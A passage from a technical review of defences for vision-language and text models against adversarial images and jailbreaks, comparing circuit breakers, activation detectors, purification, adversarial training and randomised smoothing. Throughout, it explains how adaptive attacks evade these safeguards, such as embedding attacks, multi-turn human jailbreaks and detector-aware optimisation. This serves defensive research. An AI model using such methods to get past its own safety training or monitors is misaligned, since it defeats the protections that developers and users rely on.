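| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 |

The attack stopped working as the inputs came to look more ordinary. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attack cannot be both stealthy and successful, but their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion.

The attacker only needs a score below 0.5, but this loss keeps pulling the input towards the exact centre of the ordinary data, which weakens the attack for stealth the attacker doesn't need. The average score crosses 0.5 somewhere between weights of 1 and 10, but the experiment included no weights in between. Even at a weight of 1, where the average is above 0.5, some of the 42.1% of attacks that worked may have scored below it. The paper doesn't report the most important figure, which is how many attacks both worked and escaped detection.

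A better attacker could train a smooth copy of the isolation forest and stop penalising the input once it passes. The attacker could also match the four numbers of one ordinary input that already lies near the boundary, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched class scores.

In a second test, Yeon and colleagues optimised a text suffix and an image separately to make the model begin its reply with the same affirmative opening. Together, they worked 86.4% of the time without FlowGuard and 11.2% with it. But neither optimisation took the detector into account, so this was a fixed attack rather than an adaptive one.

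FlowGuard normally examines only the first token, so an attacker could also aim for an ordinary opening followed by a harmful continuation. Examining three tokens caught another 2.1% of adversarial inputs but tripled the delay. FlowGuard makes known attacks much less effective, but it has not been shown to resist a capable adaptive attacker.

### Delay, lost accuracy and false alarms

These defences also slow the model down and affect ordinary users. Of the defences in the table, MirrorCheck captions the image, generates a new image from the caption, and compares the two images. CIDER compares the image with denoised versions of it.

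| Defence | Time per input | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 2.3 s for purification | CIFAR-10 accuracy falls from 94.8% to 91.4% |
| DiffCAP | 1.1 s for purification | No noticeable loss of image quality, by its designers' account |
| PDA, full version | 15.5 s in total, against 4.5 s undefended | VQA-v2 accuracy falls from 88.6% to 87.9% |
| FlowGuard | 1.3 s before the answer | Average accuracy falls by 2.4 points |
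| MirrorCheck | 4.5 s before the answer | Average accuracy falls by 9.0 points |
| CIDER | 8.5 s before the answer | Average accuracy falls by 10.4 points |

Only the last three times were measured on the same hardware. Lighter versions of PDA take 5.5 to 10.5 seconds, but they are usually somewhat less robust on VQA-v2. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, their accuracy under attack was between 58% and 65%, compared with 47% for the undefended model in the same test.

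A defence can reduce accuracy much more for some users than it does on average. On VizWiz, a set of often blurred or badly framed photographs taken by blind people, CIDER lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 35.2%, and MirrorCheck lowered it to 38.1%. FlowGuard lowered it only to 53.8%.

FlowGuard wrongly blocks 2.4% of ordinary inputs. If one input in a thousand is an attack, it raises about 24 false alarms for each attack it catches, even if it misses none.

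## Defences that change or watch internal representations

A defence that cleans the image fails as soon as one perturbation survives, because the model itself has not changed. Developers can instead retrain the model so that harmful content leads to internal activations it cannot use, or leave the model as it is and monitor its activations for signs of an attack.

### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training does little once a jailbreak has got past the opening words of a reply. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful content, whatever the input. If training makes those states unusable, the developer doesn't need to foresee each attack. They call the method circuit breakers and its main version representation rerouting.

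The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds small trainable matrices to a second copy. Both copies process two sets of text. The harmful set contains dangerous requests and answers that an uncensored language model wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse. Let r(x) be the frozen copy's activations for a text x at a chosen layer, and r′(x) the second copy's. For a harmful text x_h and a retained text x_r, training minimises

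L = c_h · max(0, cos(r(x_h), r′(x_h))) + c_r · ‖r(x_r) − r′(x_r)‖₂

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so minimising the first term turns harmful activations away from their original direction. If the original activations were (1, 0) and the second copy computes (0.8, 0.6), the term is 0.8. It falls to 0 if the second copy computes (0, 1), and stays at 0 if the activations turn further, to (−0.6, 0.8), because the maximum replaces negative values with 0. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Later layers learned to use activations in the original direction, so they presumably cannot use those in the new direction well.

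At step t of T, the rerouting weight c_h is α(1 − t/2T) and c_r is αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training therefore begins almost entirely with rerouting and ends with equal weights. For the text models, training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

A model that refuses a harmful request never reaches the internal states that this training is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept the answers, so that the model processed harmful text as if it had already begun to comply. Llama-3 already refused fairly reliably, so they also added refusals to its retain set to preserve that behaviour.

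### Results on text

The defence cut the average success rate across nine attacks and a test with no attack from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. In one of the attacks, prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues. The success rate of prefilling fell from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B, so the defence seems to work even when the answer starts out compliant.

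The models also refused harmless requests more often, 3.4% of the time instead of 2.0% for Mistral and 6.2% instead of 2.2% for Llama-3. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Zou and colleagues report losses of less than 0.1 points. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a loss of 0.18 after retraining Llama-3 with the official recipe. But the version that Zou and colleagues released scored 0.76 points higher than the undefended model, and nobody has explained why. Results for the released model may therefore not hold for other models trained the same way.

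Zou and colleagues also trained on one category of harm at a time. Protection was strong within that category, but protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to it. Developers who use this method need good examples of the harms, though they may not have to foresee the attacks.

### PGD against a vision-language model

To protect LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, the team retrained its language model and froze the image encoder and projector. An image perturbation therefore changes the visual tokens as much as before, so the defence has to act in the language model. To create the training data, the team used a VLM to describe photographs and an uncensored language model to write harmful requests and answers based on the descriptions.

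The test used 133 harmful requests with images, from MM-SafetyBench and another standard collection, HarmBench. The team ran PGD for 1,000 steps with a budget of 32/255, aiming for an affirmative opening, and labelled the answers by hand. The table shows how often each version complied:

| Version | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| With a prompt asking it to refuse harmful requests | 12.0% | 96.2% |
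| With circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Under attack, the defended model complied with 19 requests, 84% fewer than the original model's 121. The safety prompt worked fairly well without an attack but gave no protection against PGD. Circuit breakers had little effect on the model's general ability. Its score on MMMU, a broad set of questions about images, fell from 34.7% to 34.2%.

The original model complied with 103 of the requests even without an attack, so much of the improvement comes from making a permissive model refuse. PGD still raised the defended model's compliance from 3 requests to 19, but it affected far fewer requests than before. Attacks succeeded on 22.9% of requests involving illegal activity and on none of the requests for hate speech.

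The attackers had full access to the model but did not account for the defence in their loss. The loss rewarded only an affirmative opening, and circuit breakers can interrupt an answer after it has begun, so PGD could achieve its target and still get no harmful answer. For attacks on text, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that circuit breakers almost always stopped GCG when it aimed for an affirmative opening, but that an attack whose objective was based on the meaning of the model's answers often succeeded.

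The team apparently also made a separate image for each request, so the test doesn't measure resistance to universal images. Literature searches found no adaptive image attack on this multimodal version, though one may exist. The 14.3% comes from a single test by the defence's designers.

### A stronger attack on text embeddings

Zou and colleagues also tested the text models against an attacker who doesn't have to use real words. This attacker inserts embeddings, the vectors that normally represent tokens, and optimises them with no limit on their size. Zou and colleagues reported attack success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3.

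Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these rates suspiciously low, because unlimited attacks on continuous inputs normally succeed every time. They noticed that the original attack was very sensitive to its step size, so they switched to steps that use only the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. They also started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters, which the models had tended to continue after producing the target opening. They generated 20 answers per request during the attack and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful.

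| Attack on text embeddings | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

Part of the rise to 100% comes from giving the attacker more tries, so the middle row is the fairer comparison with the original. In that row, success still rose more than threefold on Mistral and fivefold on Llama-3, although Schwinn and Geisler had not tuned their settings. They also checked some of the automated judge's verdicts by hand. They found one mistake among 20 supposed successes and three harmful answers among 20 supposed failures, so the judge's errors don't explain the increase.

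The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so circuit breakers gave no protection against an attacker with this much freedom, though the weakness is not unique to them. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for closed models and relevant mainly to open ones.

They attacked through unrestricted text embeddings rather than bounded images. An image also reaches the language model as continuous vectors, but the attacker can only use vectors that the encoder and projector produce from a valid image. With a budget of 32/255, that image must also stay close to the original. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't establish that an adversarial image would defeat the multimodal version. It does show that the retrained text models could still write harmful answers and that one of the original tests used a weak attack, which makes it more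 important to repeat the image test with a stronger one.

### Jailbreak images on a fusion model

Rando and colleagues provide more direct evidence about images. They added circuit breakers to Chameleon-7B, training the defence only on text. They then optimised new images and text suffixes against the defended model, without limiting how much the images could change.

| Attack | Undefended | With circuit breakers |
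|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| One image per request, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| One image per request, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Universal image, 1-hot shortcut, 10 training requests | 53.8% | 3.8% |
| Universal image, embedding shortcut, 20 training requests | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| GCG text, one suffix per request | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Refusal direction subtracted, 20 training requests | 81.3% | 5.0% |

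Training on text clearly helped against image attacks too. In the last row, the defended model rarely gave a harmful answer even with the refusal direction subtracted, so its protection can't depend on refusals alone. This fits Zou and colleagues' idea of disabling the harmful states themselves.

Much of that protection came from answers that made no sense. With the best universal image, the defended model refused 53.8% of requests, answered 10.0% harmfully, and did neither for the other 36.2%. Rando and colleagues found that circuit breakers often made the model produce gibberish, which their judges sometimes misclassified as a successful jailbreak, so they didn't count any answer with more than 15 special characters as a success. This rule is sensible, but it might exclude a harmful answer that contained computer code.

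The attack again used an objective that didn't account for the defence, and its success depended heavily on one setting of the 1-hot shortcut. On the undefended model, changing that setting from 6 to 8 reduced the success rate from 71.3% to 46.8%. If Rando and colleagues kept the value that suited the undefended model, retuning it for the defended model might produce a stronger attack. Their results are good evidence that circuit breakers stop ordinary jailbreak images on this model, but they don't rule out a successful adaptive attack.

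### Attacks in ordinary language

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated circuit breakers on text models without changing the embeddings, with a 100% success rate on HarmBench. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, although the harmful set used to train circuit breakers consists mainly of harmful answers and need not contain any jailbreaks.

People can also get past circuit breakers by spreading a request over several messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human testers jailbroke the circuit-breaker model on 51.7% of 240 requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. The testers succeeded on 70.4% against Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls and had withstood nearly every attack in its designers' tests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the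 Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes Crescendo, another multi-message attack, as highly effective against circuit breakers too. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so these results do not contradict their tests.

Circuit breakers also do little to protect a user whose model reads a planted image, unless the attacker wants the model to produce plainly harmful content. Zou and colleagues point out that the method doesn't prevent a model from mislabelling an image, because no label is harmful in itself. It presumably also doesn't prevent a planted image from making the model add an attacker's web address to an otherwise ordinary answer.

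### Detectors that read activations

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it, so a detector can use information that the model fails to act on. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that activations at the end of a user's request differed between harmful and harmless requests whether or not the model refused.

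Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers on activations from their harmful and retain sets, and replaced the answer with a refusal as soon as the classifier flagged any token as harmful. They set the threshold so that the classifiers caused about as many false refusals as circuit breakers did. With the better classifier, attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama-3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers in this test didn't know about the classifier, and Zou and colleagues warn that attackers can generally defeat such classifiers easily.

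Two papers from 2026 confirm the warning for other detectors. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examines a detector that looks for internal signs of a harmful request and of a jailbreak. Its designers had reported that, in some settings, no adaptive text attack succeeded. In Derya and Sunar's main tests, their attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded on up to 47 of 100 requests, or 53.4% of those for which the search found a candidate attack. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples didn't solve the problem.

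Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, used adaptive attacks against four detectors: HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF, which read activations, and GradSafe, which reads gradients. On the text model Vicuna-7B, none of the detectors caught any of the attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the best detector caught 28%.

### Replacements that follow several layers

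Both teams propose a replacement that follows the activations across several layers. Derya and Sunar's measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It then compares the resulting 15 numbers f with their average μ and covariance Σ for harmless prompts, and does the same for openly harmful ones:

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

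This distance accounts for how much each number normally varies. A shift of 0.06 is unremarkable if the number usually varies by 0.1, but large if it usually varies by 0.02. The detector flags a prompt that is far from both groups.

The detector caught all 164 examples of the attack that had defeated JBShield, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. A new attack designed against it succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps. But Derya and Sunar stopped each attempt at 600 steps, and the average attempt used 514, so an attacker who allowed more steps might do better. The detector was worse than JBShield at catching some existing attacks. For example, it caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, which writes fluent jailbreaks, while JBShield caught 77%.

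Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a detector that keeps a set of harmless and harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks them by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. An isolation forest, also used in FlowGuard, flags unusual sequences of ranks. In the main adaptive test, the detector caught 76% of attacks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 17% of attacks on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

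Each estimate is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector missed. This is accurate only if the two are independent. If the attacks that worked were also the most likely to escape detection, the true rates would be higher. A ranking also has no useful gradient, so the attackers had to optimise substitutes, and they tried three. With one of these, the detector caught every attack at most of the settings that put more emphasis on evasion. Those settings should make attacks harder to catch, so that substitute was probably a poor guide to the detector's behaviour.

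The new detector also wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless questions that contain words associated with crime or violence, compared with 32% for HSF. Its reference collection included questions from the same source as the test, which may have helped, but adding such questions to that method's training data only reduced HSF's rate to 27%.

Both replacements might do worse against images, which are easier to optimise than text. Derya and Sunar didn't test attackers who control the embeddings, and they cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which such attackers got past similar detectors.

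Some activation detectors already handle images. *SALLIE* (2026) presents one that uses a single pass through a vision-language model to look for both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on two VLMs, using only ready-made jailbreak images, such as pictures of text. They report that on LLaVA-1.6 it scored a random attack higher than a random harmless input with probability 0.940. This is barely above the 0.928 for HiddenDetect, which had missed nearly every adaptive text attack. Scores on ready-made images therefore can't show which detector would withstand an attacker who optimises the image against it.

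## Adversarial training and certified guarantees

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model at every training step and trains it on the resulting images, so the model cannot memorise a fixed set of attacks. Certification proves that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Both have withstood adaptive attacks better than other defences, but adversarial training gives only partial protection and the proofs cover only very small changes.

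### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

minimise over θ:  E_{(v,y)} [ max over δ of L(θ; v + δ, y) ],  with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The attacker chooses a perturbation to maximize the loss inside the brackets, while the developer chooses weights to minimize the resulting loss. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the model. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD, which doesn't prove that the trained model will resist every allowed perturbation.

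In each training step, the developer takes a batch of images, shifts each one to a random point within the budget, and runs several steps of PGD with the weights fixed. The developer then holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss. The next training step needs new perturbations because the model has changed.

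Suppose a classifier has two pixel values, measured relative to mid-grey, and its score w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ should be positive for this image. Both weights are 1, the pixel values are 0.8 and 0.1, and the budget is 0.2. The attacker lowers both values by 0.2, which reduces the score from 0.9 to 0.5. With the standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, a single update gives:

| Training | Image used | New w₁ | New w₂ |
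|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Adversarial | (0.6, −0.1) | 1.23 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training raises both weights because both pixel values are evidence for the right answer. Adversarial training lowers the second weight because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.2 can reverse the sign of a value of 0.1. Over many steps, the model learns to rely less on evidence that the attacker can reverse. That evidence was useful on unaltered images, which is one reason adversarial training reduces accuracy on them.

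### Why adversarial training has held up

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a model on attacks made with seven PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Those last two figures are low, but they held up when Athalye and colleagues tested this defence and broke most of the others they examined.

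Adversarial training adds no rounding step, random transformation or detector that could mask the gradient. The results also pass a basic check for masking, because direct attacks did more damage than images transferred from an independently trained copy of the network, which left accuracy at 64.2% after seven steps.

The training attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at this budget, the network overfitted to the images that method produced and had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

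### Retraining only the image encoder

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the caption with the highest cosine similarity. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training breaks this match between images and text. TeCoA, a method that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2022, therefore keeps the captions in the loss. If g is the image encoder and t_k is the caption vector for class k, TeCoA trains g to minimise

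L_TeCoA = max over δ of −log [ exp(cos(g(v + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(g(v + δ), t_k)) ]

This training is supervised, since every image needs a label y. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two problems with it. The loss involves only the classes in ImageNet, the training set, so the encoder's vectors for anything else can drift. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on the length of the vectors. If training doubled the length of every image vector, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's projector would receive inputs twice as large as those it was trained on.

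Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor captions. It keeps a frozen copy g₀ of the original encoder and minimises

L_FARE = max over δ of ‖g(v + δ) − g₀(v)‖²

The encoder learns to map a perturbed image to the vector that the original encoder produced for the clean image. The loss takes the maximum over perturbations δ, including δ = 0, so it also keeps the vectors of clean images close to the originals. A developer can then swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model.

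Schlarmann and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder with ten-step PGD for two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that these settings improve on TeCoA's original two PGD steps and budget of 1/255, so the comparison is fair to TeCoA.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and can exceed 100.

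| Encoder (training budget) | COCO captions, CIDEr: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

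Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA end to end, first running 100 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, against several correct captions or answers. They then attacked the images that had withstood this first round, using higher numerical precision. FARE performs better than TeCoA on clean images, but at a perturbation budget of 4/255 it has no advantage on VQAv2 when both are trained at that budget. Even the best encoder in the table loses more than half its performance at 4/255.

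Making the model produce a chosen sentence is harder than making it answer wrongly. Each attempt paired one of six sentences with one of 25 images and ran 10,000 iterations of APGD at 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder, and none succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and the result applies only to this perturbation budget, so Schlarmann and colleagues' conclusion that stealthy attacks of this kind are "no longer possible" is too strong.

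### Successors that retrain more of the model

Later methods that retrain only the encoder have brought modest gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improves on FARE by an average of 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4 percentage points of question-answering accuracy at 8/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE and outperforms both. *AdPO* (2025) trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images over the outputs an attack produces.

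Training an encoder adversarially from the start, on far more varied images, has helped much more. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a new CLIP model this way on a web-scale collection of images and captions. They then applied the min-max objective to LLaVA's instruction tuning:

minimise over θ:  E_{(v,q,a)} [ max over δ of J(v + δ; q, a) ]

where a is now the correct answer to question q. The attacker raises the loss on that answer, and training lowers it again.

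Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, a model tuned at that budget scored 104.4 on COCO captions and 64.9% on VQAv2, compared with 52.8 and 30.5% for LLaVA with a FARE encoder. At 8/255, a version tuned at that larger budget scored 81.3 and 52.4%, compared with 30.4 and 20.7% for LLaVA with FARE. Part of this lead may come from the new encoder's larger size and higher image resolution.

Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the loss in clean performance as little to none, but this depends on the baseline. In one test, the model tuned at 4/255 scored 73.8% on VQAv2, above the 71.5% of ordinary LLaVA with a lower-resolution encoder. In another, ordinary LLaVA at the new encoder's resolution scored 76.6%, compared with 74.1% for the model tuned at 4/255 and 69.4% for the one tuned at 8/255.

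*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) built LLaVA around existing encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on a large scale. Its best version scored 76.6 on COCO captions under attacks at 4/255, against 35.1 for FARE. A follow-up, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), makes a better-controlled comparison because its main robust encoder is the same size as CLIP's. Its scores are averages over two caption sets and four question sets, with all attacks at 8/255. The ensemble attack uses several correct answers and attacks the hardest images a second time.

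| LLaVA version | Captions: clean | APGD | Ensemble | Questions: clean | APGD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

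Most of the gain over FARE comes from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning adds a little more, mainly on questions under the ensemble attack. FARE appears three times as robust on captions under a single APGD run as under the ensemble, so a still stronger attack might lower all of these scores.

AdPO did better than FARE in the same study, but the ensemble attack still severely reduced its performance. These figures cannot be compared with those of Wang, Xie and colleagues, because the same FARE model scored 30.4 on COCO at 8/255 in their tests but only 17.9 in this study.

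Adversarial instruction tuning fails if the encoder is not already robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder and got a "completely crashed model". Malik, Naseer and Khan found that clean caption scores fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and that robustness to the ensemble attack was zero. They suggest that the fragile visual features from a non-robust encoder destabilise the link between images and text. Even with a robust encoder, they got better results by freezing it and training only the projector and language model. Training the encoder as well cut the caption score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

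Whole-model training matters more at larger budgets. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that attacks at 16/255 forced a chosen sentence in 65.0% of 60 attempts on LLaVA with a FARE encoder. The rate was 20.0% on their model tuned at 4/255 and 3.3% on the one tuned at 8/255. At this attack budget, the perturbations against their models seemed to contain visible parts of the target sentence. Visible text would make an attack much easier for a person to notice, although the model may still read it.

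### Robust encoders against universal jailbreak images

These tests measure wrong captions, wrong answers and forced sentences. To test jailbreaks, Schlarmann and colleagues ran the universal attack of Qi and colleagues directly against LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. They then counted how many of 40 harmful requests the model complied with:

| Budget of the attack | Original CLIP | TeCoA (4/255) | FARE (4/255) |
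|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

At perturbation budgets up to 32/255, eight times the training budget, the attack had almost no effect on the robust versions. At 64/255, it made the model comply with 10 more requests with FARE and 24 more with the original encoder, so robust encoders weaken universal jailbreak images at large budgets but do not stop them. Six of the 10 requests were for attacks on people's identity, similar to the hateful sentences used to optimise the image. The model complied with only two of the 13 requests about crime, up from one.

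Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. They tried only one kind of attack, and Rahmatullaev and colleagues' varied affirmative openings would be a harder test. They also did not test an unconstrained attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan report that their models, which were not trained on jailbreaks, also produced much less toxic text under white-box jailbreak attacks of every strength they tried.

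### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can disrupt an adversarial perturbation. In tests by Malik, Naseer and Khan, noise raised an ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, even when the attacker averaged over the noise. But they say the improvement does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses noise to make robustness provable.

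Take any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier G by majority vote over noisy copies of the image:

G(v) = the class that f returns most often for v + η,  η ~ N(0, σ²I)

If f returns the top class with probability p, and p is above one half, then G gives the same answer for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 1% of the distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

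The proof bounds how far the top class's share of the vote can fall. Shifting the image by δ also shifts all its noisy copies by δ. The share is lowest when a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies that f assigns to the top class from the rest. It is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which equals one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = R. The proof holds however the attacker chooses δ, so a better attack cannot overturn it.

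For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, more than ten times the radius. Even changing every value by one level (1/255) gives a length of about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee. An attacker who changes values by four levels stays within the radius only if they change fewer than 1% of the values.

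More noise gives a larger certified radius but destroys the picture. To certify a radius of 6.1 with p = 0.99, σ would have to be 2.6, several times the full range from black to white. The proof doesn't cover images outside the certified radius, but they aren't necessarily vulnerable.

The developer also has to estimate p by running the model many times. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only 0.95.

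### Why open-ended text is harder to certify

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so noisy copies of an input can produce the same label, but a VLM can word the same answer in many ways. If each token of a 50-token output matches the most common answer with probability 0.98, given that the earlier tokens matched, the full answer appears in only 36% of runs. There is then no majority answer to certify.

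A guarantee can cover a property of the answer instead of its wording. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the randomized smoothing guarantee for functions that return 0 or 1. A judge could return 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The guarantee would then apply to the judge's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

A majority is also too weak a standard for harmful text. Suppose 1% of noisy copies of an image draw a harmful answer to some request. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee at the edge of the 0.58 radius is only that harmful answers stay at or below 50%. To keep them at or below 5%, a developer who returns a single answer could allow a perturbation of ℓ2 length

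0.25 × (2.33 − 1.64) ≈ 0.17

This would be a guarantee for one image and one request, so the developer would need a new calculation for each request that arrives.

### Cost, clean accuracy and the budget

With ten-step PGD, each training step takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the usual compute. Training their encoder took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, while the adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 took a day and a half on 32 GPUs. A developer who starts from a published robust encoder avoids most of that compute. Smoothing uses much of its compute after training, because every certified answer requires running the model many times.

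Average scores can hide large losses of clean accuracy on individual tasks. Across 13 image datasets other than ImageNet, Schlarmann and colleagues measured average accuracies of 73.1% for the original CLIP, 61.1% for FARE and 54.2% for TeCoA, with the latter two trained at 4/255. On recognising car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA. Large-scale training reduces these losses but does not always remove them. In tests by Malik, Naseer and Khan, one encoder trained this way lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 42.9% to 22.6%. Another, trained only on images with captions, lowered it to 39.0%.

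A developer who trains with a small perturbation budget to limit the loss of clean accuracy may get no protection against larger perturbations. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained TeCoA and FARE versions of BLIP, an image-text model, apparently with a budget of 1/255. When they attacked text-to-image search with APGD at 4/255, the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time on the undefended model, 88.9% with TeCoA and 92.4% with FARE. Both defended versions also lost about seven percentage points of clean accuracy. Tian and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result agrees with the sharp decline of FARE at 16/255.

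A perturbation budget restrains only an attacker who has to keep the image looking normal. When such an attacker makes someone else's model misperceive a picture, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that refusal training does not help, because the model's description matches what it perceives. A robust encoder is the more relevant defence in that case. A user who jailbreaks a private copy of a model has nobody inspecting the image, so they can exceed any budget the developer chose. They can also start from noise, which leaves no ordinary picture for a certificate to protect.

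## How robustness should be reported when the attacker has full access

Two teams tested LLaVA with the same robust encoder, FARE, at the same budget and got very different scores for its captions. Both scores can be right, because robustness scores depend on the attack as well as the model, and two teams rarely run identical attacks. Readers can compare such scores only if researchers report exactly what the attacker could do.

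### What a claim has to specify

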